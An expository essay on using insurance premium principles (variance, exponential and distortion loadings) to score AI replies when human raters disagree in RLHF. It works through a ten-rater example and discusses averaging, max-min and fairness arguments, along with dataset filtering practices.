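# Premium Principles for Pricing Disagreement Among Raters of AI Outputs

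## How a set of ratings becomes a price

Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots, pay people to score or compare sample replies, then train the models to produce more of what these raters liked. This method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Training requires a single number for each reply, but raters disagree. If eight people like an answer and two dislike it, developers have to combine the ten opinions into one score, and they usually take the average.

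Insurers have a similar problem, because they must set one price for a policy before they know how much it will cost them. Actuaries, who calculate these prices, call a rule for setting them a premium principle. Under most premium principles, the price is the average claim plus an extra amount for the chance of a claim far above the average. If we treat a rater's dissatisfaction as a claim, any of these rules can be used to score a reply on which raters disagree.

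### Reward models

Computers can check the output of some tasks, for example by running tests on a piece of code, and developers can train on the result. Ordinary conversation has no such check. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) observes that general-purpose training therefore still relies on reward models. Developers train a reward model on human judgements to predict how people would rate an output. It is usually a language model with a new final layer, so that it takes a prompt and a reply and returns one number.

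The human judgements come as ratings or as comparisons. A rating is a score for one reply on its own, say from 1 to 5. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) describe a public dataset from Nvidia in which at least three raters scored each reply from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other attributes. They trained a reward model to predict these scores by minimising the squared error. This amounts to averaging the raters' opinions, because the mean is the number with the smallest total squared distance from a set of ratings. If eight raters give a reply 5 and two give it 1, the best prediction is 4.2, a score that none of them gave.

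In a comparison, a rater sees two replies to the same prompt and says which is better. According to Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, of a course on RLHF, almost everyone trains on comparisons and keeps ratings on the side. The standard tool is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which ties the chance that reply $y$ beats reply $y'$ to the gap between their scores:

$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y) - r(y'))}}$$

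Equal scores mean even odds, and if $y$ scores about 1.39 higher, it wins four times in five. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. Lambert's *Lecture 2* derives the loss function step by step.

Comparisons also lead to an average, but of a different quantity. Developers pool all raters' choices. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) writes the training target as a pooled win probability, the plain mean over $n$ raters of each rater's chance of preferring $y$ to $y'$. *PEBS* (2026), a paper on differences in how raters use a scale, says such pooling produces a reward model that fits the average rater but no actual rater. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) present a theorem that the fitted scores rank replies by their average chance of beating a randomly drawn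 rival, given unlimited data and a score free to take any value for each reply. This is the Borda rule from voting theory. Because it averages wins, its ranking can differ from one based on average satisfaction.

Developers can use a trained reward model to choose among a language model's replies. In best-of-N selection, the language model generates N replies to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the highest-scoring one. In rejection sampling, developers generate and score replies to many prompts, often 10 to 30 per prompt, and fine-tune the language model on the highest-scoring replies.

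Full reinforcement learning changes the language model itself to raise the expected reward minus a penalty for drifting from the original model. According to Halpern and colleagues, the ideal result gives each reply a new probability proportional to its old probability times $e^{\kappa r}$, where $r$ is the reward and $\kappa$ sets how strongly the developer optimizes for it. With $\kappa = 10$, a reward advantage of 0.2 multiplies the odds of one reply over another by about 7.4. Training therefore depends on the size of the reward gaps, and even a small gap can shift a lot of probability, whereas best-of-N selection depends only on the order of the scores.

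### What an insurer charges

An insurer sells a policy without knowing what it will cost. The eventual cost is the claim, $S$. For a house, $S$ might be zero with probability 0.99 and 200,000 dollars with probability 0.01. The customer pays a fixed premium, $P$, at the start.

*On Additive Premium Calculation Principles* (Gerber, 1974) defines a premium calculation principle as a rule $H$ that assigns a premium $P = H[S]$ to any risk $S$. The premium depends only on the distribution of $S$, meaning the possible amounts and their probabilities, so two policies with the same distribution cost the same, whoever holds them. Expenses and commission are added separately and are not considered here.

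The simplest principle charges the mean claim, $E[S]$, which actuaries call the net premium. For the house it is 2,000 dollars. Tsanakas and Desli (2005), in *Measurement and Pricing of Risk in Insurance Markets*, explain why insurers want more: the net premium takes no account of how variable the claim is, or of the insurer's aversion to risk. A policy that costs exactly 2,000 dollars every time has the same net premium as the house, yet only the house can cost the insurer a hundred times that premium. The amount above the mean is the loading:

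$$\text{loading} = H[S] - E[S]$$

The systematic study of these rules goes back to Hans Bühlmann's 1970 textbook *Mathematical Methods in Risk Theory*. Tsanakas and Desli credit both Bühlmann and the economist Harry Markowitz. In his paper, Gerber then looked for the rules under which the premium for two independent risks combined equals the sum of their separate premiums. Much of the later work also starts with a property and looks for the rules that have it.

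### From ratings to claims

Larger claims are worse for an insurer, whereas higher ratings are better. To use an insurer's formula on ratings, we first convert each rating into a complaint $L$, defined as the top of the scale minus the rating. On a 1-to-5 scale, $L = 5 - R$, where $R$ is the rating, so a 5 becomes a complaint of 0 and a 1 becomes a complaint of 4.

| Insurance | Ratings of one reply |
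|---|---|
| Claim $S$ | Complaint $L$ |
| Probability of a claim of a given size | Share of raters with a complaint of that size |
| Net premium $E[S]$ | Mean complaint $E[L]$ |
| Loading | Charge for disagreement |
| Premium $H[S]$ | Price of the reply, $H[L]$ |

The developer selects the reply with the lowest price. Because $E[L] = 5 - E[R]$, this is the same as selecting the reply with the highest value of

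$$5 - H[L] = E[R] - \text{loading}$$

which is the mean rating minus the charge for disagreement. The flip leaves the variance alone, since turning a set of numbers upside down does not change how far apart they are.

If someone puts raw ratings into an insurer's formula without flipping their sign, the formula adds the loading to the mean rating. Choosing the highest result then rewards disagreement among the raters.

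Once ten raters have answered, their ratings are fixed, so the probabilities come from imagining that we draw one rater from the panel at random and record that rater's complaint. If two of the ten gave a 1, the draw produces a complaint of 4 with probability 0.2. With probabilities defined this way, the mathematics of premium principles applies unchanged. Whether a split among people should be treated like an insurer's uncertainty is a separate and harder question.

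Nobody pays the price of a reply, so the number needs another meaning. In one of the interpretations Tsanakas and Desli describe, an insurance premium is an amount that leaves the insurer no worse off for having sold the policy. Similarly, the price of a reply can be the size of complaint that, if every rater had it, the developer would consider just as bad as the actual mix of complaints. A reply with a price of 1.3 is then as bad, in the developer's view, as one that every rater scored exactly 1.3 points below full marks.

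Gerber's restriction to distributions also means that the price depends only on how many raters gave each score, not on who they were. If the two dissatisfied raters come from the same minority on every prompt, a premium principle gives the same prices as it would if different people were dissatisfied each time.

Ratings are easier to price than insurance claims in one respect, because complaints have an upper limit. A complaint on a 1-to-5 scale is at most 4, so the mean, the variance and the other averages that premium principles use are always finite. Some insurance claims have no upper limit, and Gerber allows for infinite premiums, which mean the risk is uninsurable.

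The translation requires ratings or a substitute for them. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that comparisons identify only differences between rewards, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the model's fit to the data unchanged. Scores learned from comparisons therefore have no fixed maximum from which to measure a complaint.

### Two replies, ten raters

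Suppose ten raters score two replies to the same prompt on a 1-to-5 scale. All ten give reply A a 4, while eight give reply B a 5 and the other two give it a 1.

Every complaint about A is 1, so the mean is 1 and the variance is 0. Complaints about B are 0 with probability 0.8 and 4 with probability 0.2. The mean is $0.2 \times 4 = 0.8$. The mean of the squared complaints is $0.2 \times 16 = 3.2$, so the variance is $3.2 - 0.8^2 = 2.56$. This treats the ten raters as the whole population. If they were a sample from a larger one, we would divide by nine instead of ten and get about 2.84. B is better on the average alone, because its mean complaint is 0.8 and A's is 1.

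Panels like B's are common enough to matter. In HelpSteer2 data that keep each reply's individual ratings, Wang and colleagues found both low and high helpfulness scores in about 24% of cases.

Comparisons also favour B. If each rater prefers whichever reply they scored higher, B wins by eight votes to two, and the Bradley–Terry gap is 1.39 in its favour. If a third rater then drops B from 5 to 1, B's mean complaint rises to 1.2, so A has the better average, but B still wins the comparison by seven votes to three. The plain average responds to strong dissatisfaction in proportion to its size, while a vote count records only which reply each rater prefers.

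Common ways of cleaning the data can remove disagreement before anyone averages the ratings. For HelpSteer2, if the first three raters differed by more than two points on helpfulness, the project recruited two more and kept the three scores in closest agreement. Under this rule, B would enter the dataset with a perfect rating and a complaint of 0, whichever of its ten raters were chosen. Two of the ten gave a 1 and the rest gave a 5. If the first three included a 1, their scores would differ by four points, so the project would recruit two more. At least three of the five would then have given a 5, and the rule would keep those three scores.

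If the surviving scores still differed by more than two points, the project dropped the sample, though it acknowledged that such differences can reflect individual preference as well as misunderstanding. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used a similar routine for comparisons in the successor dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference*. They collected three to five judgements per pair, kept the three that agreed most, and rounded their average to the nearest whole number. They discarded pairs on which even those three differed widely, on the grounds that the task was too subjective or that raters had missed something.

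A premium principle needs the full set of complaints, including the two 4s that the filter would delete. A's complaints are all equal, so a principle that adds a loading only for spread prices A at exactly 1. B's price starts from its mean complaint of 0.8, so the choice switches from B to A once B's loading exceeds 0.2, which is a twentieth of the distance from the best complaint to the worst.

The oldest and simplest way to load a premium is to add a fixed percentage to the mean, so that the price is $(1 + \theta)E[L]$, but this can't make B's price higher than A's. With $\theta = 0.5$, A's price is 1.5 and B's is 1.2. With $\theta = 2$, they are 3 and 2.4. B stays a fifth cheaper at every percentage because the loading depends on the mean level of complaints and not on their spread. To change the decision, a loading has to grow with the spread, which the variance, exponential, Esscher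 and distortion principles each measure differently. Each principle has a setting for how heavily it weights spread. We can compare the principles by finding the setting at which B's loading passes 0.2 and working out what a developer would have to believe about those two unhappy raters to choose it.

Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) already use the exponential principle to select replies in *DARC*. They say that the usual training methods implicitly average over differing preferences. They apply the principle to satisfaction, with a minus sign in front of the ratings, and call the loading a risk premium. The comparison with the other principles has no single source, because it applies the translation above to results that actuaries and economists proved about money. The crossover points for A and B come from putting their complaints into the formulas.

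## What rater disagreement is, and whether it should cost anything

Two of the ten raters gave reply B a 1. They may have made a mistake. They may have reported their own reaction accurately, and about a fifth of future users will react the same way. Or perhaps the developer owes these two people something, however many others like the reply. The ratings are the same in all three cases, but different people would bear the loss, and a loading would cover different things.

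### Three readings of a split vote

Some questions have a correct answer, such as whether a reply states the right dose of a medicine. The ten scores are then ten measurements of one quantity, and disagreement is measurement error. If the panel gets it wrong, everyone who relies on the reply suffers. A loading would pay for the chance that the reply is worse than the panel's verdict, which can be much smaller than the split suggests. Say B is either completely right (a true score of 5) or dangerously wrong (a true score of 1), with even odds beforehand, and each rater independently judges such replies correctly four times in five. After a vote of eight to two, the odds that B is right are

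$$\left(\frac{0.8}{0.2}\right)^{8-2} = 4^6 = 4096 \text{ to } 1$$

so the expected complaint is about 0.001, not 0.8. This depends heavily on the raters being equally reliable. If the two dissenters are the only pharmacists on the panel, the developer should probably believe them and not the other eight.

On other questions, raters disagree without anyone being mistaken. Some users like a chatty tone and others can't stand it, and the developer doesn't know which kind of user will read the reply. The panel then works as an opinion poll, and B is a gamble with a one-in-five chance of a complaint of 4. In this case, which is the closest to insurance, the user who dislikes the reply bears the loss, and a loading would account for exposing users to the gamble.

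Disagreement may also involve no uncertainty. Suppose B takes a side in a political dispute, and the ten raters are everyone it affects. Two of them lose so that the other eight can have the reply they want. A loading then penalizes B for imposing that loss on the two, and its size depends on a view about fairness rather than an attitude to risk.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides the work of annotators along similar lines. In the "extension" model, annotators apply the developer's judgement to cases the developer has no time for. In the "evidence" model, they inform the developer about something independent of the developer's views, either a fact or the opinions of a community. In the "authority" model, their judgement gives the developer a reason to act because they represent the public, and Coyne compares them to a small legislature. A split vote counts as error in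 the extension model, and also in the evidence model when the evidence is about facts. Evidence about opinions fits the case of the unknown user, and the authority model fits the case of conflicting claims.

According to Coyne, how a developer should aggregate ratings depends on the annotators' role. When annotators stand in for the developer or report on a fact, a yes or no from the panel is usually enough. When they report on community standards, the developer should keep the percentage split, because the panel is there to measure how opinion divides. Coyne leaves the rule open for the authority model, since choosing one takes further moral argument. Majority rule is the usual default, and it is easier to accept if the people who lose one vote can expect to win others. A premium principle is one possible rule for this model.

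The right interpretation also varies by task. Coyne treats ratings as evidence about facts for medication doses, as evidence about preferences for the offensiveness of song lyrics, and as an exercise of authority for whether a model should take a stance on a disputed election. Tone is mainly for the developer to decide. A single loading on an overall helpfulness score would therefore mix several kinds of charge, and Coyne recommends separate annotation pipelines for separate qualities.

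What a loading reflects also depends on how the developer recruits the panel. Coyne reports that OpenAI set out to match its researchers' preferences in its 2022 InstructGPT project, and tended to reject candidates who agreed with those researchers less than 75% of the time. In its RLHF work the same year, Anthropic let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not filter them by agreement. On a panel like OpenAI's, a loading would mostly reflect mistakes and hard cases, because the screening has already removed many people with other views.

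### How much disagreement is systematic

If most disagreement were error, better information should reduce it. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) cites a 2019 study by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, who asked annotators whether one sentence follows from another. On many items, disagreement persisted both when the researchers collected more judgements and when they gave annotators more context. The result about context is stronger evidence against error as the main explanation, because random slips would also persist in a larger panel. The 2026 paper separates one rater's own indecision from differences between raters. This requires repeated or more detailed answers from the same rater, so a dataset with a single rating per person is not enough.

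In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for disagreement in which both sides have legitimate grounds. Their opening example is the date of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957 for the Federation of Malaya or 1963 for the formation of Malaysia. Twenty Malaysian participants marked replies as acceptable or not, with three participants and three replies for each of 107 prompts. On 79% of the prompts, at least two replies were each accepted by two or more participants, so picking a single winner would discard a reply that most of the panel accepted.

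That percentage is weaker evidence than it looks. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 replies they judged, or 65%. If they had accepted replies at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more replies with majority support. The participants' written reasons are stronger evidence, and Chua and colleagues use them to show that some of the discarded replies reflected coherent local or practical considerations.

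Other disagreement comes from the instructions. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, give the example of a tired user who asks for health advice. An annotator might prioritise accuracy, referral to an expert or calming the user, and each priority favours a different reply. In two widely used safety datasets, they found that annotators had a great deal of discretion over such priorities and often used it arbitrarily. Coyne suspects that vague instructions explain part of the low agreement in the field, because annotators told to check for helpfulness don't know whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own opinion. A loading on raw ratings charges for all of this disagreement at the same rate.

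### Where the insurance analogy breaks down

An insurer eventually learns what a policy cost, because the house either burns down or doesn't. The disagreement about B isn't settled this way, since all ten ratings exist at once and B continues to please eight people and displease two. We can apply the formulas by imagining a random draw from the panel, but no such draw takes place for a fixed group of people.

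Insurers also reduce their risk by selling more policies. For the house with a 1% chance of a 200,000-dollar claim, the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is about 19,900 dollars, or ten times the mean. For 10,000 such houses with independent fires, the standard deviation of the average claim is 199 dollars, so the insurer can charge each customer a far smaller loading and be just as safe.

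Adding raters makes the estimated mean complaint more accurate but doesn't resolve the raters' disagreement. The standard deviation of complaints about B is 1.6, so the error in the estimated mean is typically about 0.5 with ten raters and 0.05 with a thousand. But if the panel of ten was representative, around 200 of the thousand will still give B a 1. A loading for error should therefore shrink as the panel grows, while a loading for conflicting claims should not.

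The law of large numbers also weakens the developer's own reason for a loading. If a million unrelated users read B, their mean complaint will be almost exactly 0.8, so the developer faces very little uncertainty about the total. Each user still faces a gamble, but a developer who adds a loading for that risk does so for the users' sake, whereas an insurer adds one to protect its own reserves.

An insurer pays every claim from the same account, so customers who don't have a fire cover the cost for those who do. The eight satisfied raters don't compensate the other two. Over many prompts, a user's good and bad experiences can balance out, but only if different users are dissatisfied on different prompts. Suppose every user has an independent 20% chance of a complaint of 4 on each of 100 prompts. More than nine in ten users will then have an average complaint between 0.5 and 1.1. If instead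 the same fifth of users dislike every reply, their average is 4 and everyone else's is 0. Premium principles don't take into account who is dissatisfied, so a developer who cares about users who are dissatisfied every time has to track users or groups across prompts.

### Strict and lenient raters

Some raters give a reply a 3 and others give it a 4, even though they think equally well of it. An insurer's formula counts this as disagreement. If one of the eight raters who liked B became stricter and scored everything a point lower, that rater would give A a 3 and B a 4.

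| | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean complaint before | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Mean complaint after | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Variance before | 0 | 2.56 |
| Variance after | 0.09 | 2.49 |

B's advantage on the mean is 0.2 both times, because the strict rater moves both means by the same amount. But the variance rises slightly for reply A, on which everyone agreed, and falls for reply B, because the strict rater's score for B has moved from 0 towards the panel's average. Any loading that grows with the variance therefore rises for A and falls for B, though nobody's opinion of either reply has changed.

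In general, let $\ell$ be the complaint a rater would make on a common scale and $b$ the rater's strictness. Then

$$\text{Var}(\ell + b) = \text{Var}(\ell) + \text{Var}(b) + 2\,\text{Cov}(\ell, b)$$

If the same raters score every reply, $\text{Var}(b)$ is constant across replies and can't affect a choice based on the mean and variance, but the covariance can. The covariance is positive when the strict raters also dislike the reply, and negative when they like it, as in the example.

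A strict rater can also distort the comparison of means. If the strict rater is one of the two who already gave B a 1, that score can't go lower, so only A's mean falls and the gap grows to 0.3. And if different people rate A and B, a strict rater on one panel lowers the mean of only one reply.

Developers can correct for strictness by subtracting each rater's average score across many replies from that rater's individual scores. But a rater for whom the model works badly, perhaps because it handles their dialect poorly, will also have a low average. The correction would then remove a real and persistent complaint as if it were strictness.

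### What insurers do when their experts disagree

Insurers often have to set prices on conflicting advice. Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011), in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, studied how 80 professionals from US insurance companies, nearly two-thirds of them actuaries, do this. They imagined insuring 1,000 homes against flood, hurricane or fire, with a claim of 100,000 dollars for each home damaged. Two modelling firms advised them on the probability of damage. In one version both firms said 1%, in another both gave a range from 0.5% to 2%, and in the third they disagreed, with one saying 0.5% and the other 2%. Each participant saw all three versions, each with a different hazard, and named the lowest premium they would charge before expenses.

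The average one-year premium was 25% higher when the firms gave the same range, and 30% higher when their estimates conflicted, than when they agreed on 1%. Cabantous and colleagues conclude that insurers dislike both kinds of ambiguity. But an insurer with no aversion to conflict could average the two conflicting estimates, 0.5% and 2%, to get 1.25%. That raises the expected claim from 1,000 to 1,250 dollars, so this insurer would also charge 25% more. The researchers tried to allow for this, but they print the averaged figure as 1,125 dollars instead of 1,250, which would make the remaining loading look too large.

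The reported averages leave about 4% as a charge for conflict, but they are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers. The medians rose more, by 50% to 92.5% across the ambiguous versions, so the insurers probably did charge something beyond the average. An insurer who priced on the worse estimate alone would have doubled the premium. The overall difference in premiums between conflict and shared vagueness was not statistically significant, and for fire the premium was 8.3% lower under conflict.

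The participants' opinions of the firms suggest how they interpreted the disagreement. In the fire scenario, 44% thought at least one firm had not done its work well when the two firms disagreed, compared with 15% when the firms agreed. Insurers have plenty of data on house fires, so the participants had reason to expect a correct figure and to blame a firm for missing it. The difference was not significant for floods and hurricanes. The experiment is evidence about how insurers price possible error, and it has little bearing on disagreement among people with conflicting claims.

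Not all theories of choice under conflicting advice lead to a loading. *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024) describes a patient whose advisers put the chance of good health at 20% and 80%. If the advisers are doctors, the model's patient is cautious and acts on a 38% chance. If they are friends without medical training, the patient leans towards the optimist and acts on 53%. Relative to the 50% average, disagreement leads to a surcharge when the advisers are credible and a discount when they aren't.

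Actuarial theory also offers several methods. *A decomposition of general premium principles into risk and deviation* (2020) includes two for an insurer with a set of plausible models. The insurer can charge the highest price any model gives, or weight the models by plausibility and add a charge for the uncertainty about which is right.

Papayiannis and Yannacopoulos (2022), in *Convex Risk Measures for the Aggregation of Multiple Information Sources*, first blend the experts' forecasts into one distribution. They then look for the distribution with the highest expected loss, after subtracting a penalty for its distance from the forecasts. If the loss depends on a single factor $Z$ and equals $a + bZ$, the price is

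$$E_{\text{blend}}[a + bZ] + \frac{\gamma b^2}{2}$$

where $\gamma$ is the insurer's aversion to uncertainty. The loading has no term for how far apart the experts are. Two experts whose forecasts differ only in their averages, of 500 and 2,000 dollars, produce the same price as two who both expect 1,250. This is because the penalty counts only distance beyond the minimum that any single distribution could achieve, so the spread among the experts cancels out. A method designed for conflicting experts can thus charge for uncertainty and still charge nothing for the conflict.

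### The case for charging nothing

The economist John Harsanyi published the classic argument for a plain average in 1955. Applied to raters, it has five premises.

1. Each person ranks gambles by the expected value of some utility function.
2. The developer, choosing for everyone, also ranks gambles by an expected value.
3. If every person is indifferent between two options, so is the developer.
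4. Everyone's utility has the same unit and the same weight.
5. Complaints measure lost utility in proportion, so a complaint of 4 is four times as bad as a complaint of 1.

Harsanyi proved that, under the first three premises, the developer must maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities. The fourth makes the weights equal, and the fifth turns the result into the mean complaint. On this argument, a loading would count people's dislike of risk twice, because their utility functions already include it.

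For ratings, the fifth premise is probably the most open to doubt, because the steps on a 1-to-5 scale may not be equal. Suppose a complaint of 4 is $k$ times as bad as a complaint of 1. Then A causes 10 units of harm in total and B causes $2k$, so A is the better reply whenever $k$ is above 5. Someone who accepts the rest of Harsanyi's argument could therefore want a formula that gives extra weight to large complaints. The loading would correct for the unequal steps without implying that disagreement is bad in itself.

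The economist Peter Diamond objected to the second premise in 1967 because it makes a coin toss between two people no better than handing the prize to one of them, although the toss gives both a chance. The same objection applies when a model's replies disappoint the same users every time. On Harsanyi's premises, spreading the disappointment across users would be no improvement unless it also reduced the total.

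In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) also arrive at the average, but they start from what comparisons can reveal. They divide users into types, each with its own reward function. Comparisons identify only differences between rewards, so each type's rewards are known only up to a constant, which can differ between types. A sound aggregation rule should therefore rank replies the same way whatever the constants are. They prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of the types' rewards plus a constant meets this requirement. They treat equal weight per user as the natural choice because any other weighting needs a strong justification.

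One of their examples shows how rules other than averaging can fail. Ninety per cent of users give reply $y_1$ a reward of 0.5 and $y_2$ a reward of 1. The other 10% find $y_2$ offensive and give the two replies 0.5 and −10. A rule based only on the less satisfied type of user picks $y_1$, because 0.5 is better than −10. Adding 20 to both of the minority's rewards changes none of their choices, but it raises those rewards to 20.5 and 10. The majority is then the less satisfied type on both replies, so the rule switches to $y_2$. The average picks $y_1$ in both versions, which protects the minority, whereas standard training on comparisons would favour $y_2$.

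The unknown constant creates the same problem as the strict rater. The proof applies fully when developers have only comparisons. Ratings supply a zero point, so a loading on ratings has a definite value, but how far developers can trust that value depends on how similarly people use the scale.

Another example from the paper clearly shows disagreement about values. Three equally common types of user judge summaries of different lengths. A short summary gets rewards of 0, 4 and 0, a long one gets 4, 0 and 0, and a medium one gets 1 from everybody. The short and long summaries average 1.33 and the medium one averages 1. Shirali and colleagues criticise standard training for preferring the medium summary, and call this "mediocrity promotion". Using a premium principle with a loading for disagreement above a third of a point would lead to the same choice, but as a deliberate compromise that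 gives every type of user some reward.

Even if the average is the right goal, training may miss it. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured the shortfall by dividing the best achievable average utility by the average utility a method delivers. They call this ratio distortion, a term from voting theory unrelated to the distortion principles in insurance. They showed that for RLHF with diverse users, distortion can grow exponentially with $\beta$, which measures how reliably people's choices follow their utilities.

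Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026), trace that growth to a mismatch between the replies in the training comparisons and those the original model tends to produce. With clipped rewards and no mismatch, the ratio grows only in proportion to $\beta$, the best possible rate. With a mismatch, in a typical case, it grows roughly as $\beta B$, where $B$ bounds the logarithm of the ratio between the two distributions. So diversity among users does not by itself ruin the average, and developers have less reason to add a loading to repair it.

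These are worst-case guarantees, and they can be loose. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, give the best ratio that any method can guarantee when it learns from one comparison per user:

$$\frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{e^{\beta} + 1}{e^{\beta} - 1}$$

This is about 1.08 for $\beta = 1$ but 5 for $\beta = 10$, so in the worst case users could get a fifth of the best possible average. The results also take the average as the goal without justification. Gölz and colleagues call satisfying users on average "a minimal requirement for pluralistic alignment", so pluralistic alignment may require more.

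### Giving more weight to the dissatisfied

The philosopher Derek Parfit described a "priority view", in which helping people matters more the worse off they are. For complaints, this means averaging a function of each complaint that rises more and more steeply. If we use the square, for example, A scores 1 and B scores 3.2, so A is better. Under a related transfer axiom from economics, moving some complaint from a more dissatisfied person to a less dissatisfied one, without reversing their order, should not make things worse.

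Giving severe complaints extra moral weight uses the same calculation as correcting for an uneven scale, but for a different reason. The correction is for cases where a complaint of 4 is more than four times as bad for the rater as a complaint of 1. A developer can give the 4 extra moral weight even if it is exactly four times as bad. We can't tell from the ratings whether a steep function is correcting the scale or adding moral weight.

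The priority view also usually concerns how people's lives go, and it is doubtful that a low rating shows anyone is badly off in that sense. A comfortable user who hates a joke has no special claim. The argument is stronger when the stakes are high, as with medical or legal advice, or when the same people repeatedly receive poor replies.

Max-min goes furthest in this direction by considering only the worst-off person or group. In *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024), Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues fitted separate reward models to groups of annotators with similar preferences, then trained a language model to raise the lowest expected reward among the groups. In the running example, the worst complaint is 1 for A and 4 for B, so A wins under max-min.

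Applied to individuals, though, max-min would reject B if it had one critic among a million admirers. A reply's score also tends to fall as the panel grows. If 1% of people would give a reply the lowest score, a panel of ten has about a 10% chance of including one, and a panel of a hundred has a 63% chance. Applying the rule to groups avoids the worst of this, but differences in strictness become a serious problem, because the group that scores most harshly can decide every case. Max-min is also among the rules excluded by Shirali and colleagues' proof when developers have only comparisons.

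### Serving different replies to different people

A developer may not need to choose between A and B. If the eight raters who like B get B and the other two get A, the complaints are eight 0s and two 1s, with a mean of 0.2. The mean is much higher when everyone gets the same reply, whether A or B, and no loading can bring it down to 0.2 because a loading only changes which single reply is chosen.

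In an even starker case from Brodkey and colleagues, two equally common types of user prefer different replies, and each type values its favourite at 1 and the other at 0. Any fixed reply, or fixed mix of the two, has an average utility of 0.5. Giving each type its favourite raises the average to 1. Their method learns a policy that depends on which groups a user belongs to. These groups can overlap and can be inferred from, for example, account settings.

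They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated comparison per person. The group that fared worst got roughly 93% of the best average it could have had from a single mix (a best-to-actual ratio of 1.08). Under a method that served everyone the same mix, it got roughly 78% (a ratio of 1.28). Coffee is an easy case, since one person's cup has no effect on anyone else's. The policy also can do no better on average than a shared mix if the groups reveal nothing about people's preferences.

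Developers can also preserve disagreement without knowing who holds which view. In a 2025 paper on pairwise calibrated rewards, Halpern, Micha, Procaccia and Shapira proposed learning a collection of reward functions instead of one. For any two replies, the share of functions that score the first higher should match the share of annotators who prefer it. In the example, 80% of the functions would score B higher and 20% would score A higher. Somebody still has to decide which function to use for each user. If the choice is random, the two raters who dislike B will get it four times in five, so their expected complaint is $0.8 \times 4 + 0.2 \times 1 = 3.4$, not much better than the 4 they would have if everyone got B.

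Shirali and colleagues say a single policy is still called for when the developer can't observe a user's type, or when a widely accepted standard of truth or safety matters more than individual preference. In either case, the developer must pick A or B for all ten people.

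## The properties asked of a pricing rule

Many formulas add an amount to the mean to account for spread. Actuaries choose among them by listing the properties a sensible price should have and rejecting rules that lack them. They usually justify these properties by an insurer's need to stay solvent or by customers' ability to shop elsewhere. A panel of raters has neither concern, so a developer who adopts one of these properties often needs a different reason for it.

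A simple rule outside the four principles is useful for trying the properties out. *A decomposition of general premium principles into risk and deviation* gives it as an example:

$$H[L] = E[L] + \theta\, E\big|L - E[L]\big|$$

The loading is $\theta$ times the average distance between a rater's complaint and the mean complaint, so we call this the average-distance rule. With $\theta = 0.5$, reply A, which has ten complaints of 1, has a price of 1. For reply B, eight complaints lie 0.8 from the mean and two lie 3.2 from it, so the average distance is 1.28 and the price is $0.8 + 0.64 = 1.44$.

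### Basic properties

Anonymity means that $H[L] = H[M]$ whenever the complaints $L$ and $M$ about two replies have the same distribution. If two raters swap their scores for B, its premium is still 1.44. Insurers want this property because two policies with the same possible claims and probabilities carry the same risk. For raters, the reason is equal treatment, since a score of 1 counts the same whoever gives it. Equal treatment is more suitable for a panel that represents the public than for one whose members differ in expertise.

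If all raters have the same complaint $c$, the price should be $c$. Actuaries call this property "no unjustified loading". A cost known in advance carries no risk, so nothing justifies an extra charge. Likewise, a unanimous panel has no disagreement to charge for. Reply A's price must therefore be 1, which rules out adding a fixed percentage to the mean.

A non-negative loading means $H[L] \geq E[L]$. An insurer who charges less than the mean claim loses money on average and eventually fails. Complaints can't bankrupt a developer in this way, so here the property depends on the assumption that, of two replies with the same mean loss, the one raters agree on more is at least as good. That assumption doesn't always hold. If a tool drafts ten slogans and the user keeps one, ten that some people love and others hate may be more useful than ten that everyone finds acceptable.

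The price should also never exceed the largest complaint, so $H[L] \leq \max L$. Actuaries call this "no rip-off", because a customer charged more than the largest possible loss would do better to bear the loss. (Arratia and Gzyl (2020), in *Portfolio optimization in incomplete markets and price constraints determined by maximum entropy*, print the inequality the wrong way round.) Gerber shows that a common way of loading can break this limit by pricing a claim of 0 or 10, with even odds, at 12.5. The average-distance rule also breaks it if $\theta$ is large. With $\theta = 3$, B is priced at 4.64, while a reply that all ten raters scored 1 is priced at only 4. The harm in this setting is that the developer would choose a reply that everyone hated over one that eight people loved.

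Monotonicity compares two replies rater by rater. If $L_i \leq M_i$ for every rater $i$, then $H[L] \leq H[M]$. For an insurer, a policy that pays at least as much in every event should cost at least as much, or nobody would buy the smaller one. For raters, suppose the eight people who gave B a 5 give reply C a 2, and the other two give C a 1 as well. Nobody prefers C, so B must not cost more. But C's scores lie closer together, and a heavy charge for spread can outweigh the difference in the means:

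| | Mean complaint | Average distance | Price, $\theta = 0.5$ | Price, $\theta = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply B | 0.8 | 1.28 | 1.44 | 4.64 |
| Reply C | 3.2 | 0.32 | 3.36 | 4.16 |

With $\theta = 3$ the developer would choose C, which leaves eight people worse off and nobody better off. *A decomposition* proves that the average-distance rule is monotone for any $\theta$ up to 0.5. The paper does not require monotonicity in its definition of a premium principle, because some standard loadings are not monotone.

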